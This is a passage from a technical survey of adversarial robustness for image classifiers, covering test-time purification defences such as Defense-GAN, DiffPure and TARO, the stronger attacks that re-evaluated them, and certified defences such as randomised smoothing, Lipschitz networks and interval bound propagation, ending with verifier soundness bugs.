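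Both kinds of defence use similar components. All nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined repeat some calculation for each input, and seven use a second network, such as an image generator or an attack detector. Three use randomness, and one compares the input with a separate collection of images.

The extra work could help for several reasons. An attacked image may differ from natural photographs in ways that a second network can detect, even if the developer doesn't know how the attacker produced it. Adapting a model to each input had already helped with naturally corrupted images. The attacker may also need much more computation, because every step of the attack has to run the whole defence.

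But acting after the attacker isn't an advantage in itself. If $P$ is deterministic, the purifier and classifier together form one fixed function of the input, which a white-box attacker can simulate before choosing a perturbation. The defence adds real robustness only if this combined function has fewer adversarial examples than the classifier alone.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built a purifier from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN contains a generator $G$, which turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Samangouei and colleagues trained the generator only on unaltered images, expecting it to be unable to reproduce an adversarial perturbation.

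To classify an image $x$, the defence looks for the closest image that the generator can produce,

$$\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and passes that image to the classifier. It searches by gradient descent from several random starting points. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with ten starting points, against single-step attacks of size 0.3 made on a surrogate model.

| Search steps | No attack | Under attack |
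|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Accuracy under attack rises with more search steps at first, then falls, because a very long search starts to reproduce the perturbation along with the digit. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Fifty steps from ten starting points took an average of 0.17 seconds. Extra starting points add much less time because they can run in parallel, though they still add computation.

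More steps also seemed to help against a white-box attack. One classifier's accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of computing a gradient through the whole search, which is gradient masking. Their black-box tests also suggest masking. The same classifier, also with 200 steps and a budget of 0.3, scored only 93.1% and 91.4% against attacks made on two surrogates, so the white-box attack had missed damaging perturbations.

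*Obfuscated Gradients* partly circumvented Defense-GAN, a purifier for handwritten digits, the same year Defense-GAN was published, leaving it with 55% accuracy. Its design also has a more basic limit. If the generator can produce an image that the classifier gets wrong, even a perfect search for the closest generated image would return that image unchanged.

### Nine defences re-evaluated

In a 2022 study, Croce and colleagues attacked nine more recent defences on CIFAR-10. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation bound was 2/255 for close-loop control and 8/255 for the others. The last column gives the same classifier's accuracy without the test-time defence, and the cost is a multiple of that classifier's running time.

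| Defence | Type | Inference cost | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated accuracy | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | adaptation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | purification | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversaries | purification | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | purification | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | purification | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
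| Close-loop control | adaptation | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP (Yoon) | purification | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive purification (Mao) | purification | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP (Shi) | purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% for close-loop control on their own copy of the defence, using the developers' attack; the developers had claimed about 50%. Croce and colleagues also had to run contrastive purification, which processes images in groups, with groups of 50 instead of 512, and this may have weakened it.

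All nine reported figures were too high. None of the five defences built on a robust classifier improved that classifier's accuracy, and the other four were far less accurate than a good adversarially trained network.

Running time also depends on the hardware and the code, so counting passes can badly underestimate it. HD needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes through the classifier, which is close to its measured slowdown of 46×. Close-loop control needs only five forward and four backward passes, yet took 59 times as long as the classifier alone.

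Some of the original tests mostly used unaltered images. SODEF passes a network's features through a calculation designed to settle at a stable value. Its developers ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifier, then tested the full defence on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier, which happened more than half the time. When Croce and colleagues instead used the strongest perturbation found for each image, whether or not it fooled the classifier, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. A larger version of SODEF had a reported accuracy of 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for its base network, but re-evaluation reduced it to 64.20%.

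The anti-adversaries defence was very unlikely to work against a strong attack. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in its current answer, which almost never changes the answer. The full defence therefore has essentially the same adversarial examples as the classifier alone, but its scores and gradients are less useful to an attacker. An attack that used only labels, with 10,000 queries per image, left both at 66.6% accuracy. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone reduced both to 63.7%.

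SOAP uses the most computation of the nine defences. It tries eleven sizes of correction on each image, with five gradient steps for each. In the developers' tests, a single-step attack often did better than a many-step one, a common symptom of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP with a version of BPDA that averaged the gradients over all the partly purified images, to push each of them towards a wrong answer. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 3.7%.

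### Why some classifiers got worse and others improved

SODEF, AID-purifier, HD and contrastive purification each made a robust classifier less robust, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. The smallest loss may be due to chance, and HD made almost no difference to two other networks. Still, there are reasons to expect a purifier to do harm.

An adversarially trained classifier has learned to label images correctly within 8/255 of its training images. HD can move every pixel value by another 8/255, so the classifier may receive an image that is 16/255 from the original, outside the range covered by its training. This extra change is riskiest for images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack but that are now close to the decision boundary.

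An attacker can also target the purifier. AID-purifier adjusts an image until another network classifies it as unattacked. Accuracy was 56.0% under perturbations made against the classifier alone, apparently better than the static model's 49.3%, but it fell to 43.8% when Croce and colleagues attacked the complete defence.

ATLD+, close-loop control, ADP and SOAP were added to classifiers that had little or no accuracy under attack, so that accuracy could hardly fall. Many kinds of processing can often undo a perturbation that only just fools an ordinary classifier. ADP, for example, adds random noise about eight times as large as the attacker's biggest change to any value, removes the noise in ten steps, and averages the classifier's scores over ten such runs. An attacker needs a perturbation that survives most of the random draws, and for some images the attack didn't find one.

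This is better than no defence, but a developer could get more protection from adversarial training. ADP's 33.7% is about half the 66.56% that a static network in the early RobustBench paper reached, and ADP takes 176 times the computation of its own classifier. AID-purifier's best result, on photographed house numbers (SVHN), also falls short of adversarial training. It raised a weak classifier's accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% under changes of 12/255, but a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

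### Purification with a diffusion model

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes adversarial perturbations from images using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove random noise. It works in three stages and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

1. Add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the image $x$, giving $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises.
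2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise and remove a little of it. Repeat this until the image is clean, usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise each time.
3. Classify the result.

With a typical schedule of 1,000 noise levels, noising an image to level 100 multiplies its pixel values by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's biggest change, and the noisy versions of a clean image and an attacked one look much alike. But the noise also hides details of the object, and the model may fill in the wrong ones if the developer adds too much. If the developer adds too little, the perturbation remains.

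Going back from noise level 100 one level at a time takes 100 runs of the diffusion network, followed by one run of the classifier. *ADBM* (2024) reports results for removing the noise in fewer steps, using either DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, or DDIM, which doesn't.

| Denoising steps | DDPM, no attack | DDIM, no attack | DDPM, under attack | DDIM, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
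| 1 | 17.58% | 91.80% | not given | 41.41% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 92.38% | 31.25% | 42.16% |
| 10 | 84.77% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| 100 | 90.49% | 93.50% | 45.83% | 41.21% |

DDPM needs many steps, but DDIM does about as well with one step as with 100. DDPM's robust accuracy with 100 steps was only about four points higher than DDIM's with one.

### Attacks through the whole purifier

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most graphics processors have. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing those results. The gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

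Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient without the solver. Where memory allowed, they computed it directly through the whole defence. Otherwise they computed it through a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the original defence.

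*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) keeps all the steps but holds only one in memory at a time. It saves the intermediate images, then works backwards, recomputing each step when it needs the gradient. It also adds a second objective, because gradients can vanish or explode over such a long chain. At several noise levels, the attack pushes the partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same level, so that the purifier reconstructs the wrong picture.

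The table compares each study's attack with an earlier one. All results are for CIFAR-10 except the last row, which is for ImageNet. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, uses the input image to guide the denoising.

| Study | Purifier | Perturbation set | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.59% | 24.06% |
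| Kang, Song and Li | DiffPure | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| Kang, Song and Li | DiffPure | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| Kang, Song and Li | DiffPure | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 78.58% | 64.06% |
| Kang, Song and Li | DiffPure | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |

Two teams using different methods reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 47% at a perturbation size of 8/255, so its true accuracy under attack is unlikely to be much higher. Kang, Song and Li report about 65% for the best other defences with the same classifier architecture. DiffPure had seemed five points more accurate than those defences, but under these attacks it is about 18 points less accurate.

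DiffPure's measured robustness depended heavily on which standard attack was used. In Lee and Kim's tests, its accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, the usual test for static models, and 46.84% under PGD with EoT. It was 81.45% under BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works well for blurring and image compression, which barely change a clean image, but is weak against diffusion purifiers because they substantially change even clean images, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

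DiffPure did make attacks require more computation. In their later experiments, Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps with 20 random draws per step, sometimes against a purifier with five denoising steps. In those tests, attacking one image took about 20,000 forward passes through the diffusion network and as many backward passes, while the defender used five forward passes for a prediction. The extra computation could deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial images, but it probably wouldn't stop someone from making one.

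Black-box attacks were also much less effective against DiffPure. In Kang, Song and Li's tests, its accuracy was 82.81% under Square Attack and 46.88% under their white-box attack. As with random noise defence, an attacker may be able to close part of this gap by repeating each query many times.

### How much depends on secret randomness

If a diffusion purifier removes perturbations, it should still do so when the attacker knows its random numbers in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), using $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and giving the attacker the model's parameters and the exact noise values for each prediction.

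With DDIM, all the randomness is in the noise added at the start, and the defence lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. DDPM also adds noise while denoising. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but this collapsed when the attacker knew the noise from both stages. Liu and colleagues conclude that these defences mostly hide the best direction of attack and are poor at removing perturbations.

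Averaging gradients over many random draws only partly helps an attacker overcome DiffPure's randomness. Under 20-step PGD, DiffPure kept 69.04% accuracy when the attacker used one draw per step and 55.96% when the attacker used ten. The average gradient leads to a perturbation that works fairly well across many draws but may not be the most damaging one for any single draw.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes around an image. It finds that they seldom restore the original response and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

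The protection still has value, since an operator can keep the random numbers secret, but it then depends on how many tries an attacker gets, as with other randomised defences. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest treating randomness and purification as separate sources of robustness. To improve purification, they train the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. This makes the purifier more robust but less independent of particular attacks.

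### DiffBreak and low-frequency changes

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) attacks diffusion purifiers with what *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes as a low-frequency attack, which alters broad areas of the picture smoothly instead of changing each pixel separately. The attack uses measures of visual similarity such as LPIPS to keep the change inconspicuous, and no $\ell_p$ norm limits its size. Smooth changes look more like the contents of a natural photograph, so a network trained to remove random noise tends to leave them in place.

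When Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on CIFAR-10, a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%. This suggests that a purifier trained only on clean images won't remove every kind of perturbation. DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 isn't necessarily zero, because the perturbation set is different. A static model might not do better either. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes also scored 0.0% under their strongest perceptual attack.

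### Purification by optimisation

Wesego and Rooshenas's own defence, TARO, also uses a diffusion model, but it adjusts the input in small steps instead of following the usual path from noise back to a clean image.

1. Make two noisy copies of the current image, one with a little noise and one with more.
2. Denoise each copy with a single run of the diffusion network. The result from the noisier copy, $u_c$, has less of the perturbation but also less detail. The other result, $u_f$, keeps more of both.
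3. Combine them into a target, $u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c)$, and move the current image towards it.
4. Repeat with new noise, 20 times in the main CIFAR-10 tests.

The number $\gamma$ controls how much detail the defence restores. If a pixel is 120 in $u_c$ and 110 in $u_f$, setting $\gamma$ to 1.4 gives a target of 106, which is past the value in the more detailed version. A second variant, TARO-2-AA, adds a network trained on the perturbations that attacks produce. It uses this network to judge whether the difference between the input and the purified image looks like an attack.

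An attacker has to compute a gradient through this inner optimisation, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose each purification step moves the image $z$ by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. The derivative of the new image with respect to the old one is

$$I-\eta\nabla^2L(z),$$

where $I$ stands for passing the change through unaltered and the other term describes how the purifier's correction depends on the image. By default, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, treats the inner gradient as a constant and drops the second term. The attack then runs without an error message but doesn't take account of the purifier's response.

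Suppose each purification step halves any change to one pixel and doesn't affect changes to another. After five steps, about 3% of the change to the first pixel remains, along with all of the change to the second. The faulty gradient is calculated as if both changes survived in full, so an attack that uses it might waste much of its budget on the first pixel.

CLIPure, an earlier defence that purifies images using CLIP, had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing term and ran AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the accuracy of both versions fell to 0.0%.

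### Comparison with the best static model

The strongest static network in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of the nine defences from 2022 reaches this, and neither does DiffPure or GDMP, but TARO might. The table gives Wesego and Rooshenas's results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack, with EoT | Gradient through the purifier | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
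| BPDA | replaced by an approximation | 88.90% | 92.49% |
| PGD, 20 steps | one-step approximation | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack | full | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | not specified | not given | 90.10% |

The basic version, TARO-2, scores 88% on the PGD test but only 71.09% on the test with the full gradient. The 88% is therefore not a good estimate of its white-box robustness, and 71.09% is no higher than the leading static defence's score.

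TARO-2-AA holds up much better. AutoAttack ran on only 128 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 92%, so chance in the choice of images can't explain its lead, but a weak attack could. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much less effective than PGD against diffusion purifiers, and TARO's PGD test used only an approximate gradient. PGD with the full gradient, many steps and many random draws would be a more demanding test. The DiffPure paper also attacked its complete defence and reported more than 70%, before other teams found better gradients.

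It is also unclear how well TARO's protection carries over to other attacks. Under $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5, the basic version scored 69.21% with the approximate gradient, while a static network scored 86.14%. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two denoised images raised TARO's score to 88.99%. In a separate test with $\gamma = 1.5$, one version with the penalty scored 87.82% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 89.05% under $\ell_2$ attacks, so the developer may not need a different setting for each norm. TARO-2-AA's result against the low-frequency attack is also encouraging, but it comes from only three trials of 64 images each.

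TARO-2-AA took 1.45 seconds to run five purification steps on 128 images, using an A100 data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 20 steps in the main tests would take about 45 milliseconds per image. Wesego and Rooshenas also used 20 random samples for the defence in their PGD tests. If each sample is a complete purification, one prediction takes about 800 runs of the diffusion network and nearly a second of processor time. The leading static defence needs one run of a 94-layer classifier per prediction.

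## Randomised smoothing and the price of a guarantee

DiffPure's measured accuracy fell by more than 20 points once other teams found better gradients, and nobody can rule out the same for TARO. A certificate removes this uncertainty because it is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the model's answer. It holds whatever search method the attacker uses and whether or not the attacker has the parameters. The certified answer may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

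### From noisy votes to a radius

The most widely used certificate for large networks comes from randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I),$$

which returns the class that $f$ gives most often for noisy copies of the image. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the operator estimates them.

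1. Run $f$ on about 100 noisy copies and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Run $f$ on a fresh, much larger set of $n$ copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the class's true vote share. The bound may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the class with the certified $\ell_2$ radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

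Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, because a normally distributed number is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Moving the image moves all the copies with it. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier, of all those that give "cat" 90% of the vote, would lose the most "cat" votes from this move. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move and 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. A move of 0.64 puts the image on that boundary, with half the copies on each side. After any smaller move, "cat" keeps its majority under every classifier with the same vote share, including the real network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula is tight, meaning that for any larger move, some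 classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network.

### The cost of certifying one image

Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the true vote share may be slightly below 100%, and its lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The table shows the resulting radius for $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, and the time needed to run the passes one after another at 5 milliseconds each.

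| Noisy copies | Lower bound on vote share | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 50 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 500 seconds |

Even in the most favourable case, a thousand times as much computation makes the radius about two and a half times as large. If 80% of the copies agree, the radius is about 0.35 with 1,000 copies and 0.41 with 100,000. Most of the copies are therefore useful only for certifying large radii.

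Running copies in batches is faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image to run 100,000 copies on one graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that rate takes more than 1,500 processor-hours.

The developer also has to choose the noise level. On ImageNet, $\sigma=0.25$ gave 67% accuracy without an attack and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 allowed 12% of images to be certified at a radius of 3 but reduced accuracy without an attack to 44%. The network usually also needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network certified 41.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 with such training and 0.8% without it.

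The guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses the perturbation before the operator draws the noise. Each certificate also has a small chance of failure. If certificates failed at the maximum allowed rate of 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The operator can reduce this risk by lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million, which shrinks the largest radius in the table only from 1.91 to 1.82.

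### Predicting without certifying

An operator who needs only the smoothed classifier's answer can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure takes a vote across the copies and abstains if the winner's lead could be due to chance. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. The procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000.

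A developer can therefore certify a test set in advance and use the faster procedure for live inputs. If a clean image has a certified radius of 0.5, a perturbation smaller than that leaves the smoothed classifier's answer unchanged, and the faster procedure returns a different class at most 0.1% of the time. But the operator doesn't know which live images have such a radius. An attacker can also move an image close to a tie between classes, still within its radius, and make the procedure abstain often, which matters if failing to answer causes harm.

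### Converting the radius to other norms

A certificate covers only its own perturbation set. If an attacker may change each of $d$ input values by up to $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation can reach $\epsilon\sqrt d$. An $\ell_2$ radius $R$ therefore guarantees only $R/\sqrt d$ in $\ell_\infty$. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{3{,}072}$ is about 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of about 2.3/255. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, the same radius covers only about 0.33/255. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. At $\sigma=0.5$, more than 99.97% of the noisy copies must agree to certify that radius.

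Changing the noise distribution doesn't remove this limit. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. Among generalised Gaussian distributions, ordinary Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise. An earlier method uses more information about the network and certifies larger radii, but takes about 100 times as long.

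Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise, so $R$ needn't stay fixed as $d$ grows. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise. The larger version can therefore take four times the noise and have four times the $\ell_2$ radius. But $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same.

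A guarantee in $\ell_2$ also holds at the same radius in $\ell_1$, because a perturbation's $\ell_2$ size never exceeds its $\ell_1$ size. A radius of 0.5 is small, though, next to the $\ell_1$ budget of 12 that Maini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

To certify rotations, an operator can classify many randomly rotated copies instead of noisy ones and express the radius as an angle. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) explains that this is difficult because pixels lie on a grid. Each rotation interpolates and rounds, so rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by 15, and the proof has to bound this error too. The paper offers a heuristic defence, one whose guarantee holds for the data distribution as a whole, and one whose guarantee holds for each individual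 image. *TSS* (2020) extends smoothing to other transformations. Gaussian blur is among the easier ones because the developer can smooth with the same kind of blur, but this approach doesn't work for every transformation.

### A diffusion model as denoiser

Smoothing works badly with ordinary classifiers because they can't recognise noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) solves this by placing a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Each noisy copy goes through one denoising step and then to the classifier. The theorem holds for any function $f$, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together without a new proof. DiffPure uses similar components but has no certificate.

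The developer only has to match the two kinds of noise. A diffusion model expects the image $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\varepsilon)$, where the smoothing noise $\varepsilon$ has variance

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The operator finds the level $t$ that satisfies this equation, scales the noisy copy and runs the model once. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, using the best of several noise levels for each radius.

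| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in 2019 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 |
| Denoiser and ready-made classifier | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 |
| Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 | not given | not given |

The ImageNet result at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the previous best. Some of the gain came from classifiers trained on extra data, but a smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on denoised images still certified 63.8% at that radius. The advantage disappears when there is a lot of noise. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, the method was 7 points below the best result, probably because the diffusion model fills in details that belong to another class.

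Ordinary multi-step denoising makes this worse because the model must generate more of the image. A more advanced sampler, which adds no fresh noise, did better than a single step. With the smaller network and $\sigma=0.5$, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

The system processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 processor, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate took about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, the 10,000 copies they used would take more than four hours, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds is for a whole batch.

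Lin and colleagues list a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 78.4% at a radius of 0.5, for UCAN, which smooths with asymmetric noise. On ImageNet, UCAN's 58.9% is well below the denoiser's 71.1%.

### Using fewer samples

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still gives tens or hundreds of thousands of samples as the usual requirement. The simplest way to use fewer is to stop sampling once the votes are clear enough, using a confidence bound that stays valid however often the operator checks it. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 41.4% to 40.9%. The reduction depends on the settings. In Park and colleagues' tests, two adaptive methods still averaged 5,883 and 7,281 passes out of a maximum of 10,000.

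Park and colleagues go further and train a second network to predict the vote shares from a single clean image. They then subtract a safety margin set using held-out images. On CIFAR-10, their method certified 70.26% of images at some positive radius with one pass, compared with 70.88% for 10,000 passes. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method saves no computation overall until about 50,000 queries.

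The guarantee is much weaker than Cohen and colleagues'. The main comparison allows a 25% chance of failure instead of 0.1%. The margin is also valid only if live images resemble the held-out ones, which an attacker's images may not. The second network has no proven robustness, so an attacker might make it overestimate the vote share.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also replaces the certificate with a faster test, but chooses the test's threshold so that the error rate stays bounded even if an attacker perturbs every image. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 passes each. The faster test certified 56.1% with 51 passes each, 50 of which were for choosing the label. Using full certification whenever the faster test rejected an image raised the share to 72.4%, but took an average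 of 829 passes per image.

Their guarantee is an average over many inputs. At most 5% should pass the test after an attack has changed the answer, but these errors may be concentrated in one class. An attacker who can choose which images to attack could exploit this.

Lin and colleagues avoid noisy passes by treating the network as linear near the image and calculating how noise would affect its scores. This takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and supposedly certifies 81.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, without training on noise. Standard smoothing certified 0.8% in the same setting. Sampling estimates the vote share directly, with a valid error bound, and the radius formula is tight, so the extra certificates can't be valid for the same smoothed classifier. The linear approximation probably overestimates the vote share, and without a bound on that error, the 81.1% isn't a guarantee.

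### Certificates without sampling

A deterministic certificate has no chance of statistical failure. One way to obtain one is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If this constant is 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the gap between two class scores can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times the size of the perturbation. A lead of 0.7 for the top class therefore certifies a radius of $0.7/\sqrt2$, or about 0.49. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build networks from layers that respect such a limit, so that one forward pass gives both the answer and its radius.

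The restriction lowers accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% accuracy without an attack, and certified accuracy of 57.2% at a radius of 0.28 and 42.5% at 0.42. Carlini and colleagues' denoiser, with the network trained only on CIFAR-10, certified 63.8% at a larger radius, 0.5, but used 100,000 times as many passes. The gap may have narrowed since. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters and reports gains of up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

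For $\ell_\infty$, developers can use interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest value each network unit could take. An image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest. SABR is a later variant of IBP. The 2025 paper compares networks trained for this kind of proof on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Perturbation bound | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
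|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

At 8/255, the networks' accuracy under attack is almost equal to their proven accuracy, so their true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. It is less than half of the leading RobustBench network's 73.71%, which was measured under attack and is not proven.

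Smoothing does surprisingly well at the smaller $\ell_\infty$ bound. The denoiser's 63.8% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 also holds at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2.3/255, and is slightly higher than SABR's result at 2/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also reports that converted $\ell_2$ certificates give the best $\ell_\infty$ results. At 8/255, smoothing would need an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, and even the fine-tuned version certified only 35.5% at a radius of 1.

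### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties for a given network. It is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. Even when the underlying method is sound, a bug in the program can produce a false proof, which is hard to notice if no attack finds a counterexample. At the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of vision-transformer problems, but these later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

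Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. They pick a perturbed input in advance and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while adversarial training makes the network resist attacks elsewhere. They then discard any case where a stronger attack finds a counterexample. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary cases so that verifier developers can't assume every case has a counterexample. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

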